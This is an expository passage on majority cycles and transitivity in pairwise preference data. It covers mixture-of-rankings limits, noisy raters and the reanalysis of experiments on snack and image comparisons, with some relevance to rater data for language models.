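The impartial culture still exaggerates the risk of a cycle. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) show why in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, which considers very large samples of raters drawn from a population, with three options. If the population has a majority cycle, the sample will almost certainly reproduce it. If the population has no cycle, the sample can show one only if all three pairs are exactly tied in the population. Among populations with three such ties, the impartial culture gives the highest probability of a cycle, 8.8%. The three researchers conjecture that the same is true with more options but do not prove it.

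List reaches a similar conclusion. He shows that some arbitrarily small departures from the impartial culture can make the probability of a cycle approach zero as raters are added, while others can make it approach one. He considers the first outcome more typical because its conditions are less demanding. One natural departure occurs when the question has a correct answer and each rater is even slightly more likely to favour it than any other option. The correct option then becomes increasingly likely to beat all the others as the number of raters grows.

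A small sample can show a majority cycle that the population doesn't have. Tsetlin and colleagues give a family of populations in which two of the three majorities are large and the third is nearly a tie. In one of them, 52% of raters rank ABC, 24% CAB and 24% BCA. A beats B and B beats C with 76% each, and A beats C with 52%, so there is no cycle. But a sample shows one whenever most of its raters prefer C to A. This happens in about 34% of samples of 101 raters, 10% of samples of 1,001 and almost none of 10,001. A single close comparison can therefore make false cycles far more common than they would be under the impartial culture.

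### More responses instead of more raters

Elections have few candidates and many voters. Preference data for language models are often the other way round, with few raters and a practically unlimited supply of possible responses to a prompt. Liu and colleagues study this situation. They prove that if at least three raters rank n responses uniformly at random, the probability of at least one majority cycle is no lower than

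1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches one exponentially fast as the responses multiply. (Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but it is the number of responses that grows.)

With more responses, at least one cycle becomes more likely because there are more sets of three that could form one, although the probability for any particular three stays the same. If we divide the responses into separate sets of three, the sets are independent under the impartial culture, and with three raters each has a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses make ten sets, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 150 responses it is at least 94%.

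Liu and colleagues extend the result to a Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. A cycle still becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows, if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits. The constants now depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

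Under the Luce model, the probability that a rater puts one response above another is the first one's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population as a whole has no majority cycle, and the cycles come from the small panel. Given enough responses with bounded weights, many will be so close in quality that a small panel's majority often differs from the population's. If the number of responses is fixed and their weights all differ, adding raters makes the cycles disappear. The cycles are therefore sampling noise for a developer who treats the raters as a sample of the public, though a developer who cares about those particular raters' views still has to deal with them.

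A cycle in a long list of responses also need not affect the best one. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all, making it a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other. However, they prove that in the same Luce model, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

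### Cycles in real elections and rankings

Political elections contain far fewer cycles than the impartial culture predicts. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and finds a Condorcet winner in all but two. Of 1,070 Scottish council elections, 1,056 had one. Under the impartial culture, almost 9% of large elections would have no Condorcet winner even with three candidates.

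The same paper finds a Condorcet winner in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Some of the rest may be ties, which are more common when few people vote. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a collection that includes sports results and city rankings as well as votes. In 86% of its elections, one option beats every other. In another 8%, one option ties with some others but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to some other option, so tracing the losses from one option to the next must eventually reveal a cycle. For the city rankings, the corresponding figures are 37%, 28% and 35%, so more than a third contain a majority cycle.

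Political elections are a poor guide to how often cycles occur elsewhere, because their large electorates remove most false cycles, and voters often see the candidates as lying along a line from left to right, which helps to prevent real ones. Raters who compare chatbot answers may share no such line, since one may care most about accuracy, another about brevity and another about tone. If these priorities lead them to rank the answers differently, three raters and three answers can be enough to reproduce Condorcet's example.

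## How strong a cycle a mixture of rankings can produce

In Condorcet's example, each option beats the next by two to one. No pool of raters with fixed rankings can produce a three-way cycle in which all three majorities are larger than that. If researchers know the margins as well as the winners, they can therefore rule out differing tastes as the only cause of a three-way cycle whose majorities all exceed two to one.

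The limit comes from the mixture-of-rankings model, also called the linear ordering or random utility model. It assumes that each judgment follows a ranking drawn from a probability distribution over all rankings of the options. P(A over B) is then the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. In the earlier pool, 45% of raters rank ABC, 35% BCA and 20% CAB. A is above B in ABC and CAB, so P(A over B) is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65.

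The distribution can take any form, from a single ranking with probability one to an even spread over all rankings. A rater's answers in one pass need not all follow the same ranking. If a student asks the dissertation advisor about a different pair on each of her three teaching days, she may choose A over B on Monday, B over C on Wednesday and C over A on Friday. Her answers form a cycle, though each follows that day's ranking. The model therefore restricts choice probabilities, not the pattern of answers in a single pass.

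Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that the same choice probabilities arise if the rater picks the option with the higher utility, where utilities vary from one judgment to the next and ties never occur. Thurstone's model is a special case, and so is Bradley–Terry, because the Luce model is a probability distribution over whole rankings and its pairwise probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula. An average of mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings, so everything below applies to pools of Bradley–Terry raters with different scores, including the two noisy groups that formed a cycle earlier.

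### The triangle inequality

Every ranking of A, B and C satisfies either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because satisfying all three or none of them would form a cycle. ABC, BCA and CAB satisfy two, and the other three rankings satisfy one. The cycle sum, P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A), is the average number of statements satisfied by the rankings in the mixture, so it must lie between 1 and 2.

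*Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* gives the condition in this two-sided form. Regenwetter and colleagues write the upper limit as P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, which is equivalent because P(C over A) is 1 − P(A over C). The lower limit is the same rule applied to the reverse cycle. Another rearrangement makes the name "triangle inequality" easier to understand:

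P(C over A) ≤ P(C over B) + P(B over A).

If the probabilities were distances, this would mean that the direct route between C and A is never longer than the detour through B.

The cycle sum also equals 1 plus the share of judgments that follow ABC, BCA or CAB. In the earlier pool of 100 raters, the three majorities were 60%, 60% and 55%, which add up to 1.75, and 75 of the raters held one of those three rankings. In the 45/35/20 pool everyone holds one of them, so the cycle sum is 2.

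In a mixture of rankings, the three probabilities in a three-way cycle add up to at most 2, so they cannot all exceed 2/3. A cycle with 70% on every pair is therefore impossible. But a single majority can be much larger. If 49% of raters rank ABC, 49% CAB and 2% BCA, then A beats B with 98%, while B beats C and C beats A with 51% each. A lopsided result in a cycle is therefore not evidence against consistent raters if the other results are close enough.

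### Longer cycles

Suppose k options are arranged in a circle. Every ranking violates at least one of the k statements that an option beats the next, so the probabilities of these statements sum to at most k − 1. The weakest majority is therefore at most (k − 1)/k, which is 75% for four options and 90% for ten. Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, notes that this limit is easy to reach. For example, if four equal groups of raters hold the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, each option beats the next in three of the four groups, which is a 75% majority.

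The limit for four options follows from the triangle inequality. The cycle sum for A, B and C is at most 2, and so is the cycle sum for A, C and D. Together they total at most 4, but this total includes P(C over A) and P(A over C), which add up to 1, so the four probabilities around the larger cycle add up to at most 3. When all four are 75%, the two triangle inequalities also imply that A and C tie. The length of a cycle matters when judging its strength, because 72% on every pair around the cycle rules out a mixture of rankings for three options but not for four.

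Usiskin also considers utilities that vary independently, so that knowing how much a rater likes A does not help predict how much they like B. The weakest majority in the cycle is then at most 61.8% for three options and 66.7% for four, and this maximum approaches 75% as the cycle gets longer. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, illustrate the four-option case with dice invented by Bradley Efron. One die has the faces 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another has a 3 on every face, so the first beats the second two-thirds of the time. Two more dice complete a cycle in which each die beats the next with the same probability.

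Condorcet's three groups exceed the 61.8% limit because their valuations are linked. Every rater who puts A first also puts C last. If a mixture of rankings produces a three-way cycle with more than 61.8% on every pair, the raters' utilities for the different options cannot be independent. Even without independence, most conceivable cycles are too strong for a mixture. In 12.5% of randomly picked sets of three probabilities, all three exceed one half. A mixture of rankings can produce only a sixth of these, or 2.1% of all sets. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculate that the figure falls to 1.1% with independent utilities.

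### Two advisors

In the story by Regenwetter and colleagues, Jim's advisor seems to have cyclic preferences, and Jim thinks of switching to Bob's advisor. Bob's advisor prefers the alumni center (A) to the library (B) 90% of the time, the library to the coffee shop (C) 90% of the time, and the alumni center to the coffee shop 70% of the time. These choices satisfy WST and look more orderly than those of Jim's advisor.

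Bob's advisor cannot be choosing the nearest place. If he were, the library would be closer than the alumni center at most 10% of the time, and the coffee shop would be closer than the library at most 10% of the time. The alumni center would then be closer than the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, wherever he starts from. But he chooses the alumni center over the coffee shop only 70% of the time.

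The table compares the two advisors with three earlier examples.

| Source of the numbers | A over B | B over C | C over A | Cycle sum | WST | Possible for a mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's advisor | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | Fails | Yes |
| Bob's advisor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.10 | Holds | No |
| Female frogs choosing between male calls | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 1.78 | Holds | Yes |
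| Invented example that violates MST | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 2.39 | Holds | No |
| Bradley–Terry model, strengths 4, 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.53 | Holds | Yes |

WST and the mixture model therefore do not imply each other. WST depends only on whether each probability is at least one half, whereas the triangle inequality depends on the sizes of the probabilities.

MST, in contrast, implies the triangle inequality. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. Under MST, P(A over C) is at least the smaller of those two probabilities, so subtracting it from their sum leaves at most the larger one. The cycle sum is 1 plus this difference, so it is at most 2. Choice probabilities for three options with a cycle sum above 2 therefore violate MST, even if they contain no majority cycle. The choices of Bob's advisor violate MST, since 0.70 is less than 0.90.

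Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that only the rationality of Bob's advisor is open to question. Even the advisor's choices do not establish cyclic preferences. He might always prefer the alumni center to the library and the library to the coffee shop, but make more mistakes when comparing the alumni center with the coffee shop. The mixture model does not allow for such mistakes, because it attributes all variation to changes of ranking.

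### The linear ordering polytope

The choice probabilities for three options can be drawn as a point in a cube, with one axis for each pair. Each ranking is a corner of the cube, because its probabilities are all 0 or 1. Six of the eight corners are rankings, and the other two are the forward and reverse cycles. A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of the six ranking corners, so the possible mixtures fill the solid with those six corners, called the linear ordering polytope.

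The triangle inequality cuts a pyramid with a sixth of the cube's volume off each of the two cyclic corners, which leaves two thirds of the cube. WST instead removes a smaller cube, half as wide as the whole, from each cyclic corner, which leaves three quarters. The pyramids and small cubes only partly overlap. The choices of Jim's advisor fall inside one of the small cubes but on the face along which the pyramid was cut off, so a mixture is still possible. The choices of Bob's advisor fall inside the pyramid but outside the small cube.

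A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), extends this comparison to five options. Five options make ten pairs, and only 120 of the 1,024 corners are rankings. The polytope fills about 5% of the space, compared with 11.7% for WST, and 2.88% of the space satisfies both. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had described models of this type as "difficult to reject". That is a fair complaint for three options, where random numbers would pass two times in three, but with five options they would pass only about one time in twenty.

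*Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) states that the triangle inequalities are also sufficient if and only if there are at most five options. In that case, if every set of three options has a cycle sum between 1 and 2, some mixture of rankings produces exactly the given pairwise probabilities.

With six options, cycle sums between 1 and 2 do not guarantee that a mixture of rankings can produce the choice probabilities. Suppose the options are A, B, C, X, Y and Z, where X always beats B and C, Y always beats A and C, Z always beats A and B, and every other pair splits evenly. Every set of three then has a cycle sum between 1 and 2. A mixture would need to place A above X with probability 0.5, and likewise B above Y and C above Z. But any ranking with A above X must place Y above B, because Y is above A and X is above B. It must also place Z above C, because Z is above A and X is above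 C. By symmetry, no ranking can meet more than one of the three requirements, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1, not the required 1.5.

A single rater could produce these numbers by holding the six firm preferences and tossing a coin for the other nine pairs. That rater's preferences contain no cycle but are not a complete ranking. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* makes the general point that probabilities outside the polytope need not mean intransitive preferences, because the model requires a strict ranking of all the options, not just transitivity.

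The example violates what *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) calls a 3-fence inequality. The other new type for six options is the Möbius ladder inequality. There are 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight, including those that keep probabilities between 0 and 1. Nobody has a complete list that works for any number of options, and there is good reason to think no list of manageable length exists.

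A researcher can check one set of probabilities without the list. For seven options there are 5,040 rankings, and a computer can search directly for weights on these rankings that reproduce the probabilities. The number of rankings grows quickly, reaching 362,880 with nine options. The triangle inequalities remain a useful check for any number of options because every mixture must satisfy them, but with this many options, satisfying them does not prove that a mixture exists.

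### Random error and noisy raters

Real raters make mistakes, but equal random error on every pair cannot create too strong a cycle. Suppose raters reverse their intended answer with probability e, whatever the pair. If p is the probability of choosing A over B without errors, the observed probability is

(1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p).

Adding this up over three pairs shows that errors multiply the gap between the cycle sum and 1.5 by 1 − 2e. With an error rate of 10%, Condorcet's majorities fall from 66.7% to 63.3%, and the cycle sum falls from 2 to 1.9. With an error rate of 50%, every answer is a coin toss, and the cycle sum is 1.5.

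The same conclusion holds for any number of options. The formula gives the proportions that would result if a share e of the judgments followed the reverse of the intended ranking. A reversed ranking is still a ranking, so the noisy proportions also come from a mixture of rankings. If the error rate is known, the limit is stricter. A cycle sum of 1.95 is possible for raters who make no errors, but not for raters who err 10% of the time on every pair.

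Errors can raise the cycle sum if their rates differ between pairs. In the invented example in the table, a rater firmly ranks ABC but errs 5% of the time on A–B and B–C and 49% of the time on A–C, which gives a cycle sum of 2.39.

Si considers a more general kind of noise, in which each rater only has to satisfy SST. With six or fewer options, a pool of such raters can produce exactly the same pooled proportions as a pool of raters with fixed rankings, so the proportions cannot show whether the raters have fixed rankings or are noisy in this sense.

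With seven options, noisy raters can produce choice proportions that no mixture of fixed rankings can. In Si's counterexample, the options are numbered from best to worst. A rater picks the better of two options almost every time if the options are at least three places apart, and slightly more than half the time if they are closer. These proportions satisfy SST. A matching mixture would have to keep each distant pair in order in nearly all of its rankings while reversing each close pair in almost half of them.

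To see why that is impossible, take these seven reversals:

3 above 1, 5 above 3, 7 above 5, 5 above 4, 4 above 2, 6 above 4, 4 above 3.

Any two neighbouring reversals in this list, or the last and the first, would together reverse a distant pair. For instance, 3 above 1 and 5 above 3 would put 5 above 1. A ranking that keeps all distant pairs in order can therefore contain at most three of the seven reversals. But if each reversal occurs in almost half of the rankings, the average ranking must contain almost 3.5 of them, so no mixture of rankings can produce this example. Bradley–Terry raters can't produce it either, because a mixture of rankings can always reproduce their choice probabilities.

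The limit on three-way cycles is the same for noisy raters who satisfy MST as for fixed rankings, however many options there are. If every rater judges every pair equally often, the pool's cycle sum is the average of the raters' sums, so it can exceed 2 only if at least one rater's sum does. That rater must violate MST, and may find some pairs much harder to compare than others or have cyclic preferences.

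These limits apply to individual judgments, but not to datasets that record only the winner of a vote among several raters on each pair. In Condorcet's pool, a randomly chosen rater prefers A to B with probability 66.7%, but the majority of three randomly chosen raters does so with probability 74.1%. The cycle sum of the recorded labels is then 2.22, even though every rater has a ranking. With nine raters per label, it is 2.57. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) studies a related model in which a majority vote across several noisy attributes decides each comparison. With only three attributes, this model can produce cycles in which every preference has a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

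### Different mixtures with the same proportions

When one mixture of rankings fits the pooled proportions perfectly, others usually do too. For example, every pair splits evenly if half of the raters rank ABC and half rank CBA, but also if equal numbers of raters hold each of the six possible rankings. The first pool has two opposed camps, which a developer could serve by fitting two sets of scores, but the second pool would need more than two.

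With three options, the shares of the six possible rankings must add up to 1, so five are free, but there are only three pairwise choice proportions from which to estimate them. With five options, there are 119 free shares and ten proportions. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, credits Fishburn with showing in 1998 that different distributions over preferences can generate identical choice frequencies.

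When a cycle among three options is as strong as possible, with a cycle sum of 2, every judgment must follow ABC, BCA or CAB, and the pairwise preferences determine the share of each group. Only raters who rank ABC prefer A to C, so their share is P(A over C). The other two shares can be found the same way. In the 45/35/20 pool, 55% prefer C to A, so the ABC group makes up the other 45%. For weaker cycles, the cycle sum gives only the combined share of the three groups.

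Assumptions about the raters can also make the solution unique. If they judge a short, a medium and a long answer, and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, only four rankings are possible. As before, everyone who prefers short to medium ranks short, medium, long, so P(short over medium) is that group's share. P(long over medium) is the share with the reverse ranking. The rest put the medium answer first, and how they divide between the other two can be calculated from P(short over long) and the shares already found. If the assumption is wrong, though, the calculation gives a precise but mistaken description of the pool.

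Lin studies a richer case, where the options are lotteries over sums of money. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choice frequencies reveal the whole distribution of preferences if every rater maximises expected utility, the average utility of the prizes weighted by their probabilities. In Lin's version of the proof, each comparison between two lotteries gives how often a weighted sum of a rater's utilities for the prizes falls below a threshold. With enough lotteries, a researcher can find the distribution of every such sum, and these distributions together determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

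Lin proves that uniqueness still holds if raters also care about disappointment. Under weighted expected utility, a different extension, it holds with three prizes but not with four or more. Small changes in the assumptions about raters can therefore determine whether their preferences can be recovered.

A researcher can avoid such assumptions by analysing each rater's full pattern of answers, as Birnbaum advises. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that the joint distribution of choices across three pairs can identify a distribution of preferences when the separate frequencies cannot. For example, both pools above split evenly on each pair, but if raters answer all three questions without error, the first pool gives only two patterns of answers and the second gives six.

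Pooled proportions cannot distinguish raters with fixed rankings from raters whose rankings change, as the earlier examples showed. Researchers use the mixture model for both. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to one person at a time, with 15 choices on each pair of five items. The probabilities then describe how often that person holds each ranking, whereas in pooled data they could describe the share of people who hold it.

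Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a similar result for a single pair. If anonymous labels split evenly, the raters may be firmly divided, they may all be wavering, or they may have no preference and pick one only because the format forces them to. More anonymous labels would not distinguish these cases. Asking the same raters again would show whether they are firmly divided, but separating wavering raters from raters with no preference also requires letting raters decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting differences between raters make two labels from different people disagree more often than two labels from the same person. For a pair that splits two to one, different raters disagree 44% of the time. If the raters' preferences are fixed and they make no errors, they never disagree with themselves. If they all draw a new ranking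 each time from the same distribution, they also disagree with themselves 44% of the time.

Jim's advisor would give the same answer twice on a Monday but might give a different one on Wednesday, so asking her twice on the same day would make her changing ranking look fixed.

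## Differing tastes or hard comparisons

Pooled proportions can violate SST because raters have different preferences. They can also violate it when all raters rank the options the same way but choose less consistently on some pairs because those pairs are harder to compare. Both explanations can fit exactly the same proportions.

Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, asked 31 people which of two snacks they would rather eat at the end of the experiment. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires the last figure to be at least 84%. Si reanalysed the data and shows that the pattern fits either differing tastes or hard comparisons.

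In the first story, everyone prefers KitKat to M&M's and M&M's to Fruit Snacks. Chocolate is harder to compare with fruit than with another chocolate, so people choose less consistently when Fruit Snacks are an option. The moderate utility model with a logistic curve can reproduce all three figures. For example, it does so if the utility gap between M&M's and Fruit Snacks is twice the gap between KitKat and M&M's, and the two comparisons with Fruit Snacks are about 10 and 11 times as hard as the comparison between the chocolates.

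In the second story, nobody finds any pair hard. Eighteen people rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks last. Twelve put Fruit Snacks first, and seven of them prefer KitKat to M&M's while five prefer M&M's to KitKat. The last person ranks KitKat first, Fruit Snacks second and M&M's last. KitKat beats M&M's by 26 to 5, M&M's beats Fruit Snacks by 18 to 13, and KitKat beats Fruit Snacks by 19 to 12, as in the experiment.

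In the first story, the 12 people who chose Fruit Snacks over KitKat all picked the snack they liked less, while in the second they all picked the one they preferred. A shop that stocked only KitKat would therefore suit everyone in the first story but disappoint 12 of the 31 people in the second.

### What the cycle sum can rule out

Raters who share a ranking cannot produce a majority cycle, however hard some pairs are to compare. Raters with different tastes can produce one, but their cycle sum cannot exceed 2 if each rater satisfies strong stochastic transitivity (SST).

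Hard comparisons can raise the cycle sum above 2. Suppose a rater ranks ABC and satisfies WST. P(A over B) and P(B over C) can each be as high as 1, but P(C over A) can be at most ½, because the rater prefers A to C. The cycle sum is therefore at most 2.5, which it reaches if the rater is certain about A over B and B over C but guesses between A and C. Raters who rank BCA or CAB have the same limit, but reach it by guessing on a different pair. The other three rankings contradict two of the three preferences in the cycle sum, which limits the sum to 1 + ½ + ½ = 2.

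A pool's cycle sum is the average of its raters' sums, so it cannot exceed 2.5 either. The same argument for the reverse cycle gives a lower limit of 0.5. A pool at the upper limit can have a strong majority cycle. For example, if three equal groups rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, and everyone is certain about neighbouring options but guesses between their first and last choices, each majority in the cycle is 83%. Without the hard comparisons, each majority would be 67%.

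If the cycle sum exceeds 2.5, at least one rater must violate WST. Changes of mind cannot explain such a sum, even combined with differing tastes and hard comparisons, because a rater whose ranking changes can be treated as a different rater at each moment. The remaining explanations are that some raters have cyclic preferences, or that some have a ranking but choose the wrong option more than half the time on some pair, perhaps because the question is misleading. Three probabilities drawn at random would give a cycle sum below 0.5 or above 2.5 only about 4% of the time.

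The table applies these limits to two of Si's examples, each of which gives the probabilities for A over B, B over C and A over C. Difficulty is "distance-like" if, as the moderate utility model requires, the difficulty of comparing A with C is no greater than the sum of the difficulties of comparing A with B and B with C.

| Account | Majority cycle possible? | Largest cycle sum | Fits 0.9, 0.9, 0.6? | Fits 2/3, 2/3, 1/3? |
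|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ranking, every rater satisfies SST | No | 2 | No | No |
| Shared ranking, distance-like difficulty | No | 2 | No | No |
| Shared ranking, any difficulty | No | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| Differing tastes, every rater satisfies SST | Yes | 2 | No | Yes |
| Differing tastes, distance-like difficulty | Yes | 2 | No | Yes |
| Differing tastes, any difficulty | Yes | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |

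The first example has a cycle sum of 2.2 and no majority cycle. One rater who ranks ABC and finds A and C hard to compare could produce it, but no pool of SST raters could. The second example, Condorcet's, could come from SST raters with different rankings, but not from raters who share one. Some pools require both differing tastes and hard comparisons. Si's two wavering raters, whose averaged choices were 65%, 65% and 90% around the circle, produce a majority cycle with a cycle sum of 2.2. Raters who share a ranking can't produce a majority cycle, and SST raters can't produce a sum that high even if their tastes differ.

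Once tastes may differ, adding distance-like difficulty changes nothing in the table. Si shows that the same holds for the pooled proportions with any set of up to five options. Suppose every child in a pool always prefers the bicycle with the bell to the plain one but chooses at random between either bicycle and the pony. The proportions are the same as if all the children preferred the bicycle with the bell to the plain one, but half firmly ranked both bicycles above the pony and half ranked the pony above both. No mix of firm rankings can reproduce the choices of a rater who is certain that A beats B and B beats C but guesses between A and C, because everyone who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C.

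Si derives a stricter limit for pools in which everyone finds the same pair hardest, even if they disagree about which option in it is better. The cycle sum plus that pair's probability in the cycle must then lie between 1 and 3. In the first example, adding P(A over B) or P(B over C) to the cycle sum gives 3.1, which is too high, while adding P(C over A) gives 2.6. If the raters agree on which pair is hardest, it must therefore be A–C. The snack proportions meet the limit for all three pairs, so they do not show which comparison is hardest if tastes may also differ.

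### Two experiments reanalysed

Si calls pooled proportions "collectively rationalizable" by a model if they are a weighted average of the choice probabilities of raters who each satisfy that model. The version discussed here, called the heterogeneity model, requires each rater to satisfy SST but assumes nothing about how many kinds of rater there are or what they prefer. A computer can check whether a set of proportions fits the heterogeneity model by searching for suitable weights on a finite list of extreme raters, whose choice probabilities are all 0, ½ or 1.

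Clithero ran the snack experiment to learn whether response times could help predict choices in a different setting, not to study transitivity. Each of the 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks, which gave 136 choices per person and 4,216 in total.

Si's second dataset comes from *PieAPP* (2018), in which Prashnani, Cai and colleagues trained software to judge how badly a distorted image differs from the original. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw an original and two versions of it and picked the version that looked more like the original. Si uses 40 originals with 15 distorted versions each. Counting each original as a sixteenth version gives 4,800 pairs, with 40 answers per pair.

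Si checked every set of three, four and five options in both datasets. The last four columns give the share of sets that violate each condition.

| Data | Options per set | Sets | SST | MST | WST | Heterogeneity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 3 | 680 | 41.8% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Snacks | 4 | 2,380 | 85.6% | 32.4% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Snacks | 5 | 6,188 | 99.0% | 57.7% | 26.4% | 0% |
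| Images | 3 | 22,400 | 29.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Images | 4 | 72,800 | 70.0% | 11.7% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Images | 5 | 174,720 | 92.6% | 24.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

In the snack data, the violation rate for three options falls from 41.8% under SST to 4.0% under WST. If all raters were alike, this drop could suggest that comparison difficulty explains most of the violations. But the heterogeneity model also removes the remaining violations, without assuming any hard pairs, and it does better on the images. The sets of options are not independent tests because they overlap. Each pair of snacks appears in 15 different triples, so one unusual result can cause several violations.

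The heterogeneity model fits more of the real data than WST does, even though it is more restrictive. With five options, it accepts 4.8% of random choice probabilities, while WST accepts 11.7%. Si concludes that the heterogeneity model explains the SST violations better than comparison difficulty does.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because it uses random probabilities rather than random answers. If 31 people tossed a coin for every choice, most pooled proportions would be close to one half. More than 99% of triples would then fit the heterogeneity model, but a quarter would contain a majority cycle and so violate WST. An even split on every pair has a cycle sum of 1.5, which is in the middle of the range that the heterogeneity model allows but on the boundary of WST, where one or two answers can tip a majority. Random answers therefore fit the heterogeneity model better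 than WST, even when tastes play no part.

The snack eaters were clearly not choosing at random, since only 4.0% of their triples contain a cycle. But noise could account for some of those cycles. In one of them, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 to 13. If the wider population were evenly split on a pair, a sample of 31 people would produce a margin at least that large, in either direction, about 47% of the time.

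The image data raise the same problem for SST. Prashnani and colleagues had collected 100 answers on each of 630 pairs to check whether a single scale was adequate. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model, found that its probabilities were close to the observed ones, and concluded that it described people's judgments well. The Bradley–Terry model implies SST, so this may seem to conflict with Si's finding that 29.8% of triples violate SST.

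The two findings are compatible because Si counts every violation, however small, and 40 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. Prashnani and colleagues calculate that the estimate is within 0.15 of the true value at least 94% of the time. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and A beats B with probability 0.80 and B beats C with probability 0.60. A must then beat C with probability 0.86. With 40 answers per pair, random variation would still make the observed proportions violate SST roughly a quarter of the time. Many of the violations that the heterogeneity model explains may therefore be due to noise rather than to tastes or difficulty. However, a good average fit over 630 pairs could hide real violations in some of them.

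### Evidence that tastes differ

The pooled snack proportions show that differing tastes are sufficient to explain the violations, not that they are the cause. Better evidence comes from a second task in the same experiment. Clithero asked the same people whether they preferred each snack to a fixed reference, a 3 Musketeers bar, and repeated each question ten times. Si counted the answers for Fruit Snacks and M&M's:

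| Preferred Fruit Snacks to 3 Musketeers | Preferred M&M's to 3 Musketeers | People |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 times | Never | 9 |
| Never | All 10 times | 6 |
| All 10 times | All 10 times | 7 |
| Never | Never | 4 |
| Any other pattern | | 5 |

Nine people therefore ranked Fruit Snacks above 3 Musketeers and 3 Musketeers above M&M's, and six had exactly the opposite ranking. If these people had shared a ranking and just found the comparisons hard, they should have sometimes changed their answers. Someone who guessed at random each time would give the same answer ten times in a row only about once in 500 attempts. Si also tested whether everyone leaned the same way on every question, using the answers for all 17 snacks, and rejected that hypothesis with a p-value below 0.001.

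People may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, so ten identical replies could reflect an initial guess rather than a firm preference. The table also doesn't show how those nine and six people would choose between Fruit Snacks and M&M's directly, unless their preferences are transitive. Even so, the table is much stronger evidence of differing tastes than the fit of the heterogeneity model, because it shows individuals who consistently disagree.

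Evidence of differing tastes doesn't rule out comparison difficulty. People with different favourites can still find chocolate and fruit hard to compare, and both causes may contribute to the same SST violation. Each person in Clithero's data answered every pair, so a researcher could check further by counting the cycles in each person's answers. Si's heterogeneity model uses only the pooled proportions, in which one person's cycle can cancel another's.

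The image data don't allow such checks, because the public version doesn't record which answers came from the same worker. Si suggests that people may perceive similarity differently, for instance if one person is bothered more by blur and another by a change of colour. That is plausible, but these data can't show whether the same people consistently objected to the same distortions.

### Evidence that some comparisons are harder

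The heterogeneity model can also fit data when comparison difficulty is the more likely cause. In the lottery experiment that He and Natenzon describe, students who were roughly indifferent between two lotteries chose a third over one of them 95% of the time but over the other only 78% of the time. The cycle sum is 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.22 = 1.67, well within the range the model allows. A researcher who saw only the pooled figures could attribute them to fixed and opposing tastes among the students, although the experimenters had adjusted the lotteries for each student to remove such differences.

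Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested directly whether some pairs are harder to compare than others. They measure how easy a pair is to compare by dividing the overall difference in value by the sum of the absolute differences on each feature. Suppose three features count equally, and option y scores 3, 15 and 5, for a total of 23. An option that scores 10, 7 and 9 totals 26, so it is better by 3. It is 7 points better on the first feature, 8 worse on the second and 4 better on the third, so its ratio is 3/19, or 0.16. An option that scores 3, 14 and 9 also totals 26, but it is only 1 point worse than y on the second feature and 4 better on the third, so its ratio is 3/5, or 0.60. The second option should be easier to compare with y, although both are better than y by the same amount. The ratio is highest, at 1, when one option is at least as good as the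 other on every feature.

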